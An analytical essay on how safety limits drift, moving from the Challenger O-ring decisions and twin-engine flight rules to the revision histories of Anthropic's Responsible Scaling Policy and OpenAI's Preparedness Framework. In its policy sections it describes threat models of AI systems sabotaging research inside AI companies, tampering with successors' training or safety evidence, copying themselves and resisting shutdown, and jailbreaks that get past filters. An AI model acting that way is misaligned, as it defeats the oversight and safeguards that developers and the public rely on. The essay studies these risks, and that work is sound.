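The formula assumes that the two engines fail independently, which is not always true. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because a fuel leak had emptied its tanks. The pilots glided to the Azores, and all 306 people aboard survived. Rules for extended flights are meant to reduce shared causes of failure, for example by restricting when one mechanic can work on both engines. No airliner is known to have crashed on such a flight because its engines failed independently.

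Regulators relaxed the required evidence as well as the distance. In 1995 the FAA allowed the new Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service, based on extra testing instead of airline experience. European regulators were less convinced and made their airlines start at 120 minutes. But in 2018, after compressor blades cracked in some Rolls-Royce engines on the Boeing 787, the FAA cut the limit for the affected aircraft from 330 minutes to 140.

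## How can drift be told apart from calculation, learning or plain error?

US regulators relaxed the limit on twin-engine flights several times, and NASA relaxed its limit on O-ring damage. Both followed approved procedures and could cite a run of safe flights. We learn nothing by calling the first case learning and the second normalization of deviance if the only reason is that the second ended in disaster. The difference must be in how people made the decisions, and researchers disagree about that even for Challenger.

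### Did managers overrule the engineers?

The Rogers Commission put most weight on the night before Challenger's launch, when managers under pressure reversed their own engineers' advice. Boisjoly and McDonald, who had both opposed the launch, gave much the same account, and the record of that night largely supports it. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch. Its managers withdrew the recommendation the same evening, after NASA, their customer, objected. Their motives are less clear. Some people suspected that Thiokol was worried about a new booster contract, and others suspected pressure from the White House, which nobody has proved. McDonald's memoir describes untruthful behaviour by some people at NASA and Thiokol after the accident, but this is weak evidence of what they believed before it.

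Vaughan replies that the managers broke no rules and that production pressure affected the engineers too. They set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that contradicted the case for waiting. By her account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the call expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing during the call.

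This makes it less likely that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, though it doesn't show that they had a good reason to reverse the advice. A bigger problem is that the commission's account explains one night's decision but not the earlier flights, which the same engineers had generally supported.

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan treats responsible people as parts of a machine. She had written that the decision to launch was unlikely to have come out differently, given the participants' cultures. Allinson answers that they had a choice and that following the rules does not excuse the managers who failed to tell their superiors about the dispute. Anyone who wants to launch must show that it is safe, because staying on the ground puts nobody's life at risk.

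In a later chapter, Vaughan wrote that NASA might have prevented both shuttle accidents, because their causes were systematic rather than random. That fits her earlier view if she means that the meeting would probably have gone the same way under the existing conditions, but NASA could have changed them. Still, McDonald worked under the same conditions and kept opposing the launch, so the conditions can't have determined everyone's position.

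Plain error played a part too. Vaughan thinks a chart of damage against temperature for every flight would have stopped the launch. Two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, drew one after the accident. She says the engineers had the data, although Aerossurance points out that it is unclear how much of it anyone had collected in one place. Leaving out the undamaged flights was a mistake in analysis that helps explain why the engineers failed to persuade NASA, but it can't explain why NASA already considered some damage acceptable.

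### Groupthink

Until Vaughan's book appeared, the dominant explanation was groupthink, according to *Astronomy*. The psychologist Irving Janis used this term for the tendency of a close group to value harmony over criticism. Its symptoms include overconfidence, self-censorship and stereotyping of outsiders. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* describes how Janis identified them by comparing bad decisions, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, with two good ones, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Comparing bad decisions with good ones is a better method than studying only disasters, though Janis had just a handful of cases.

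In *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) tried to use quantitative methods in a field that had relied almost entirely on qualitative readings. Researchers who applied Janis's list of groupthink symptoms to Challenger saw overconfidence in an agency that had never lost a crew in flight, and stereotyping in how NASA treated engineers from an outside firm.

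Groupthink fits some of the evidence. Nobody spoke when Reinartz asked for further comments, and Vaughan found that some who kept quiet had information that might have changed the outcome. But a group seeking harmony would hardly have spent the evening attacking one another's data. Vaughan gives other reasons for the silence. Some people deferred to authority, and others thought they had not worked on the boosters recently enough to speak. The 34 participants were at three sites with no video link. The engineers in Utah did not know that people at the other two sites expected NASA to call off the launch, so they could hardly have kept quiet to protect a consensus. Groupthink also explains little about the years of reviews before that night.

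### Culture or power?

Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. In his view, managers had the authority to overrule the engineers and used it. (He did not count Challenger among his own "normal accidents" either, as Allinson notes.)

Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, makes a similar complaint about research on "safety culture", which tends to assume that everyone in an organization has the same interests. Subordinates often know about a danger but can't get their superiors to believe them, a problem Silbey credits Vaughan with describing at length. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, add that encouraging junior people to speak up doesn't change the hierarchy. A trainee surgeon still needs a letter of recommendation from the senior surgeon whose decisions the trainee is supposed to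 question. Thiokol was in a similar position because it had to contradict its customers.

Vaughan does include power in her explanation, but mostly the power of people above those who worked on the boosters. In a passage that Allinson quotes, she blames "powerful elites" for compromising both the shuttle's design and the conditions in which engineers judged its risks.

The documents should show people objecting and losing if managers mainly imposed their will, and few objections if managers and engineers mainly shared a belief. NASA's records contain both patterns. Ray objected in 1977 and apparently got no reply, and Boisjoly and Ebeling objected in the second half of 1985. Between 1981 and early 1985, though, Thiokol itself supplied most of the reasons for flying. A lack of objections doesn't prove agreement, because people also keep quiet when they expect to lose. Even so, shared belief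 seems to better explain how O-ring erosion became acceptable, while managers' power seems to better explain why NASA kept flying after some engineers had changed their minds.

### Trimming the margin

The explanation closest to Vaughan's appeared eight years before her book. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals while both try to learn from experience. Repeated success makes them more confident, so they keep adjusting the system. For example, an unused safety margin can start to look like waste. This "fine-tuning" gradually lowers the chance of success, and it continues until there is a serious failure.

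The theory describes the shuttle's main engines well, because NASA deliberately relaxed its certification rules for them. It fits the O-rings less well. The damage to the seals was unplanned, not a deliberate way to save money, and people then had to decide whether to accept it. Officials also believed they still had a safety factor of three, so they did not think they were using up the last of their margin.

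The claim that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is probably too strong. Regulators extended twin-engine flights in stages while counting engine shutdowns, which could have given them a reason to stop before anyone died. No run of successes could refute the claim, because its defenders could always say the failure was still to come.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy (2024) criticize analysts for often settling on a single cause, such as normalization of deviance. The criticism is fair to many popular versions of the idea, but less so to Vaughan, who combines three causes.

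### Objections to the concept

Marcus and Nichols (1999) write in *On the Edge* that lawyers for accident victims always find a "smoking gun" of ignored warnings. Vaughan thought hindsight had distorted the commission's work, and she tried to avoid it in her own. She told Davies that she studied pre-accident documents before interviewing NASA staff, because the disaster would have coloured their memories. But she chose which documents to study knowing that a booster joint had failed. A fairer test would compare the records for that joint with those for other troublesome shuttle parts that never caused an accident.

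People also stretch the term to cover almost any bad habit, and Vaughan has encouraged this. She told Davies that the principle "applies across the board", from organizations as large as NASA to families. If normalization can involve either following rules or breaking them, the fact that people followed the rules is not evidence for or against it. The test is whether people came to treat a departure from the standard as normal, and a single violation isn't enough to establish that.

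The idea is also hard to refute before a disaster. If an organization relaxes its limits and no disaster follows, a critic can say that it hasn't happened yet. High-reliability theory, which holds that organizations with the right practices can run dangerous technology almost without accidents, had a similar problem. When some organizations had the practices but were not reliably safe, the theory's supporters either blamed poor management or changed the criteria, according to Silbey. For example, they at first ruled out learning by trial and error but later came to value it.

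Near misses are easier to study than disasters, but people can disagree about them too. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives to find out why the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Silbey treats the crash as evidence that the country had been lucky, but she also reports that the designers had built the bombs to withstand a crash and that this safety feature worked.

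One way around the problem is to leave outcomes out of the definition of normalization. Researchers can then use documents to trace how people made a series of decisions and determine whether they normalized a departure, even before anything goes wrong. Whether normalization makes accidents more likely is a separate question.

### Six questions for any case

Drift can come about in several ways. In learning, new evidence shows that the old limit was stricter than safety required. In open renegotiation, the people responsible say that they are changing the limit and defend the change, even if the evidence is incomplete. In knowing risk-taking, people believe the old limit still matters but exceed it because they think the gamble is worthwhile. In normalization, they stop regarding the departure as a departure. Six questions help to separate these:

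1. Did the organization write down a limit in advance? If not, nobody can measure how far it has moved.
2. Did it only approach the limit, or breach it? Using up a planned margin is not yet a departure from the standard.
3. Did it reclassify the condition through an approved procedure?
4. Did the new condition become the reference for the next decision?
5. Did new safety evidence justify the change?
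6. Did the people involved notice the total movement?

Any of the four patterns can involve a breach of a written limit, so the table covers only the other questions.

| Question | Normalization | Learning | Open renegotiation | Knowing risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved procedure? | Often, though habits can form without one | Yes | Yes, and the change is explicit | Sometimes |
| New reference? | Yes, usually without a decision to replace the old limit | Only as far as the evidence supports | Yes, by explicit decision | No, people still recognise the old limit |
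| New safety evidence? | Little beyond past survival, or evidence that misses the main danger | Yes, and it could have counted against the change | Perhaps, with the gaps acknowledged | Not necessarily, because the expected benefit is the reason |
| Total movement noticed? | No, or only by people with little influence | Yes | Yes, and disclosed | Yes, but sometimes concealed |

In a plain error, someone misreads a limit or miscalculates, but the standard does not change, and people return to it once they find the mistake.

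The question about procedure is the least useful for telling the patterns apart, since NASA's paperwork on the O-rings was largely in order. The question about evidence needs the most care, because people who are normalizing a departure usually have some evidence. Thiokol's 1984 case for accepting erosion included a laboratory test of a damaged ring, which the ring could have failed, so the decision then looked partly like learning. But people who relax a limit because of evidence should tighten it when that evidence no longer holds up. The FAA did so when engine blades cracked on some Boeing 787s, whereas NASA kept flying after the damage found in June 1985 far exceeded Thiokol's prediction.

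An investigator can check whether people noticed the total movement by looking for any document that compares the current condition with the original limit. The August 1985 briefing to headquarters came close to making that comparison. For the officials who heard it, continuing to fly looks less like normalization and more like knowing risk-taking, although the presenters had also assured them that it was safe. The answer can therefore vary by date and by person within a single case.

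Other cases are easier to classify. The FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash was closer to knowing risk-taking, and NASA's public defence of the Artemis II heat shield was closer to open renegotiation. Open renegotiation should include the people who bear the risk. Allinson stresses that nobody had told Challenger's crew about the O-ring problem.

None of the answers shows whether the new limit is safe, because an organization can openly agree to a reckless limit or drift into a harmless one.

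The answers can also depend on who gives them. Dekker and Nyce recount that after two puzzling crashes of earlier Boeing 737s, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's control units turned out to need a very expensive fix, and such crashes stopped after it was made. An organization that has loosened its own limits has a similar interest in describing the change as learning.

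## How has Anthropic's policy changed from version to version?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind from an AI company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The policy also has the longest revision history of any such framework. Anthropic has revised it eight times, including five times in 2026, and gives its reasons in a public change log.

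The log at the back of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares each version with the one before it, so the baseline changes with every revision. But Anthropic keeps the old texts online, so anyone can compare the current policy with the original.

### The 2023 commitment

Version 1.0 sorted models and their protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models and required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined, an approach it compared to building an aeroplane while flying it, but promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

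Anthropic later summarized the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied a pause whenever a model's capabilities exceeded what those measures could handle, although Anthropic could always rewrite the policy.

To notice dangerous abilities in time, Anthropic also had to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. A model that passed could grow only fourfold before its next test, so it should not have been able to reach that level unnoticed.

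### Version 2.0: looser rules and a new burden of proof

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 15 October 2024 introduced the terms "capability threshold" and "required safeguard". It also changed the meaning of "ASL" from a class of models to a set of protections.

The first version treated a model's ability to copy itself and operate without human help as a trigger for ASL-3. Version 2.0 replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more tests and faster work on protections, but would not automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic said it had set the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and no longer believed that abilities at that level needed ASL-3.

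It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped the sixfold margin on the grounds that nobody could yet predict so precisely how far a model was from a threshold. Anthropic would instead informally estimate how further development would affect a model's results.

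On the day the new version took effect, Anthropic published a list of its lapses under the old one. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in one subject area it had not designed them to establish the sixfold margin. The new version relaxed both requirements. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model to do its best, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that each lapse had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

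Version 2.0 also put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, which tightened the policy. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite burden, having to show that launching was unsafe. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance. It now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. However, Anthropic's board no longer had to approve the tests beforehand.

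Anthropic also made its rules for protections more flexible. It specified what ASL-3 protections had to achieve instead of listing particular measures, and it allowed different safeguards for trusted users. It stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, because it did not consider models at that level dangerous enough to need it.

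Anthropic also changed the conditions under which it might loosen its own restrictions. In 2023 it said it might do so in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Under version 2.0, it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The change log, which covers only what Anthropic considered the most notable changes, does not mention this one.

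The company also added a threshold for AI that can automate AI research, began to require written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and arranged for outside experts to comment on its assessments.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: changes before the first use of ASL-3

In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also withdrew its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Both the old promise and its replacement appear in the policy document's log, but only the replacement appears in the shorter notice on Anthropic's website.

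Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Previously, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, such as an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic used ASL-3 protections for the first time later that month.

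It gave a separate reason for each threshold that required ASL-3. The weapons threat depended on many people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. For automated research, the main worry was that an AI system would sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without anyone stealing the weights.

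### Version 3.0: what Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the new version, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

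The difference is clearest in security. In 2024 Anthropic expected that a model able to dramatically accelerate AI research would need enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. In the current policy, comparable security is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic puts that level at roughly SL4, the second-highest on a scale devised by RAND, a US research organisation. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, and improve its own ability to find jailbreaks. It still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

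In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But it could not conclude from those results that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protections required at higher levels. RAND had described SL5, its highest security level, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

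The new policy adds the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite therefore ended the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations, and both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the automated-research threshold:

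- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

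Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is clearly better and no harder to adopt, but it does not promise to delay while doing so. Some readers wondered whether these limited promises ruled out other pauses. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, clarified that they did not, and the current text commits Anthropic to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

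### Weapons, sabotage and cyberattacks

Anthropic has also changed which dangers have a threshold. In 2024 its basic weapons threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with modest technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2026 threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic did not explain the narrower scope in its announcement of version 3.0. Cyberattacks, which it listed in 2024 as a capability to investigate, are not in the current table of thresholds.

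The table has a new row for sabotage. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and those systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this is most likely to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Under version 2.0, Anthropic considered misaligned goals (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) mainly in relation to the automated-research threshold.

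In May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and it applies to weapons whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It seems to require a more capable model but sets a lower bar for harm, so it is hard to say whether the change loosens or tightens the policy overall. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

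### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. The company worries that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that other dangers would appear faster than people could prepare for them.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
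| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI that doubles the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress, probably because of automation, that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

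Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached that threshold. In the current policy, it says that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding protections.

The distinction in version 3.1 matters because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, which also depends on things like computing power. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Progress has doubled if effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, which would normally take two.

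Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. Ninefold growth is two threefold increases, so AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the help from AI. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

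In both clarifications, Anthropic adopted the reading that is harder to meet. But version 3.4 also lets Anthropic declare the threshold crossed if it expects a doubling, without waiting to observe one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in a securities filing on 10 November 2026, basing its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress.

The burden of proof has also changed again. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.4, it considers the automated-research threshold met if it determines that the conditions hold.

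Anthropic calls a model that crosses this threshold "highly capable". The wording of the threshold therefore determines when the promises to delay can apply and when Anthropic may have to submit its safety assessments to outside review.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover its public models and some that it uses only internally, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must assess the risk that remains after protections and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy cases in which its protections differed, even temporarily, from those described in the previous report.

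The reports partly address the problem of Anthropic comparing itself with competitors. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk, it can still justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add relatively little. But it must then describe how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint board members. For other reports, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

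Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a version with almost nothing removed. Separately, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

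Version 3.2 strengthened the Trust's role in April 2026. The Trust can now request an external review of any report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but still doesn't need its approval.

In July, version 3.4 tightened some of these rules and loosened others. Anthropic must now disclose each time it removes something from the public version of a report, as it had already done in its previous report. But it must show the complete version to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular security clearance, because, it said, the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. A report can also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic said would give it time to be more thorough. Version 3.4 also lets different reviewers examine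 different sections, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research before Anthropic declared the automated research threshold met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Outside reviews are still new, and GovAI notes that the Risk Reports rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

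### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, but says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Readers can check whether the goals have changed in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), a public archive of earlier wordings and dates.

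| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| List the components and costs of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for regulating AI | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
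| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants in a reward scheme | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal had the clearest test. Anthropic compared an automated system with people who had tried to get past the company's biological-weapons filters for a reward. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and it took a day or two, while the reward program had taken weeks or months.

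Anthropic postponed work on a secure research environment to concentrate on more immediate security improvements, which it thought would do more good. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and listed the controls it needed, but had done little on the physical security that the original goal included.

As part of its goal on Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic kept the document up to date and used it to assess its models, but did not test its own safety arguments as extensively as it had planned. It also checked a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals would be most useful for alignment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still plans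 to check Claude's behaviour systematically at the automated-research threshold.

In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of its data centres and promised policy proposals on independent evaluators and on the pace of AI development. Its targets for January 2027 include keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft.

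Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalize over time.

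## How have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others changed theirs?

OpenAI published its first safety framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic. It has replaced the text only once, in April 2025, so most of its changes came at once. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and issued two new versions in 2025.

### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical for each risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

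For example, a model was rated high if it enabled someone with basic training in biology to make a weapon. OpenAI could release it after adding safeguards that lowered the rating to medium, the level for a model that helped existing experts make a known weapon.

### Version 2: when safeguards are required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels because the company had not used them. The high and critical levels became capability thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that crosses the high threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that crosses the critical threshold also needs safeguards during development.

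OpenAI had planned to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, but it now called this approach flawed. That seems right, because a model that refuses every dangerous question in a test can look harmless until someone finds a jailbreak. Under version 2, staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match safeguards to each one and measure how well they work.

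OpenAI's old rule tied release to a written description of medium risk, but the new one doesn't say how much remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

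The table lists other changes between the two versions.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of the four tracked risks | Removed | Does not meet the criteria for severe harm; needs action across society | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only | Cannot be fully studied without classified information | Looser |
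| Models that copy themselves and resist shutdown | Tracked, as part of autonomy | Research only | The threat is not yet well enough understood | Looser |
| Critical level for cyberattacks | Can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Can do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | None specific to this change | Tighter |
| Misaligned models | Evidence of alignment needed at the critical level | Safeguards also needed before large-scale internal use of a model rated high for cyberattacks | Models are becoming more capable of acting on their own | Tighter |
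| Timing of tests | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, including during training | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Frequent releases need tests that scale | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and it is feasible | None | Looser |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | "Deprioritize" | Continuous testing of safeguards is more durable | Looser |

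The drills were meant to show how OpenAI itself would respond to an emergency, including under "the pressures of our business or our culture". Repeatedly attacking a model's safeguards is useful, but it tests the model and its filters, so it can't replace an exercise designed to show how production pressure affects staff.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework drew the most direct criticism. The 2023 version had defined the critical level for persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's reasons for the removal. He reported that OpenAI's own o3 model also called those reasons unconvincing and recommended keeping persuasion at least as a subject of research.

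### Thresholds that moved

OpenAI also changed what counts as high or critical in the categories it kept. In 2023, a model could reach the high level for weapons by helping an expert develop any new kind of threat. In 2025, OpenAI limited that level to helping novices. Helping an expert develop a new threat now counts only at the critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also removed the rule that a model was critical if it could enable anyone to make a known weapon.

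However, version 2 measures how much a model helps novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with those already on the market, a new model could seem to add little because the previous one was already dangerous.

OpenAI made its critical threshold for AI research harder to reach. In 2023 a model reached it if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 threshold requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A model now reaches the high level, one step below critical, if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Stronger security is the only specific protection OpenAI lists at that level. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could not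 have released a model rated high until safeguards brought the rating down to medium.

In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had crossed the revised critical threshold for cyberattacks, describing it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Under the 2023 wording, doing so in "many" systems would not have been enough. Astra might still have crossed the threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from only a general goal, a second route that OpenAI had left unchanged.

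OpenAI's change log lists 12 key changes and gives reasons for many of them. It omits the weaker promise of outside audits and the routes removed from the weapons thresholds. As with Anthropic, readers have to compare the full texts to find these changes.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

In 2023 OpenAI's requirements did not depend on what other companies did. Version 2 added a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would do less to reduce it.

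OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition should prevent a simple race to the bottom, because two companies following it could not keep undercutting each other. But a company with no such rule could still lead the others to lower their standards toward its own.

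The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it would compare an increase with the risk before or after a rival had added to it. Suppose a rival's model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add another 0.2 points. That increase is a fifth of the original risk but only a twenty-fifth of the new one. If OpenAI used the second comparison, its baseline would rise whenever rivals added risk.

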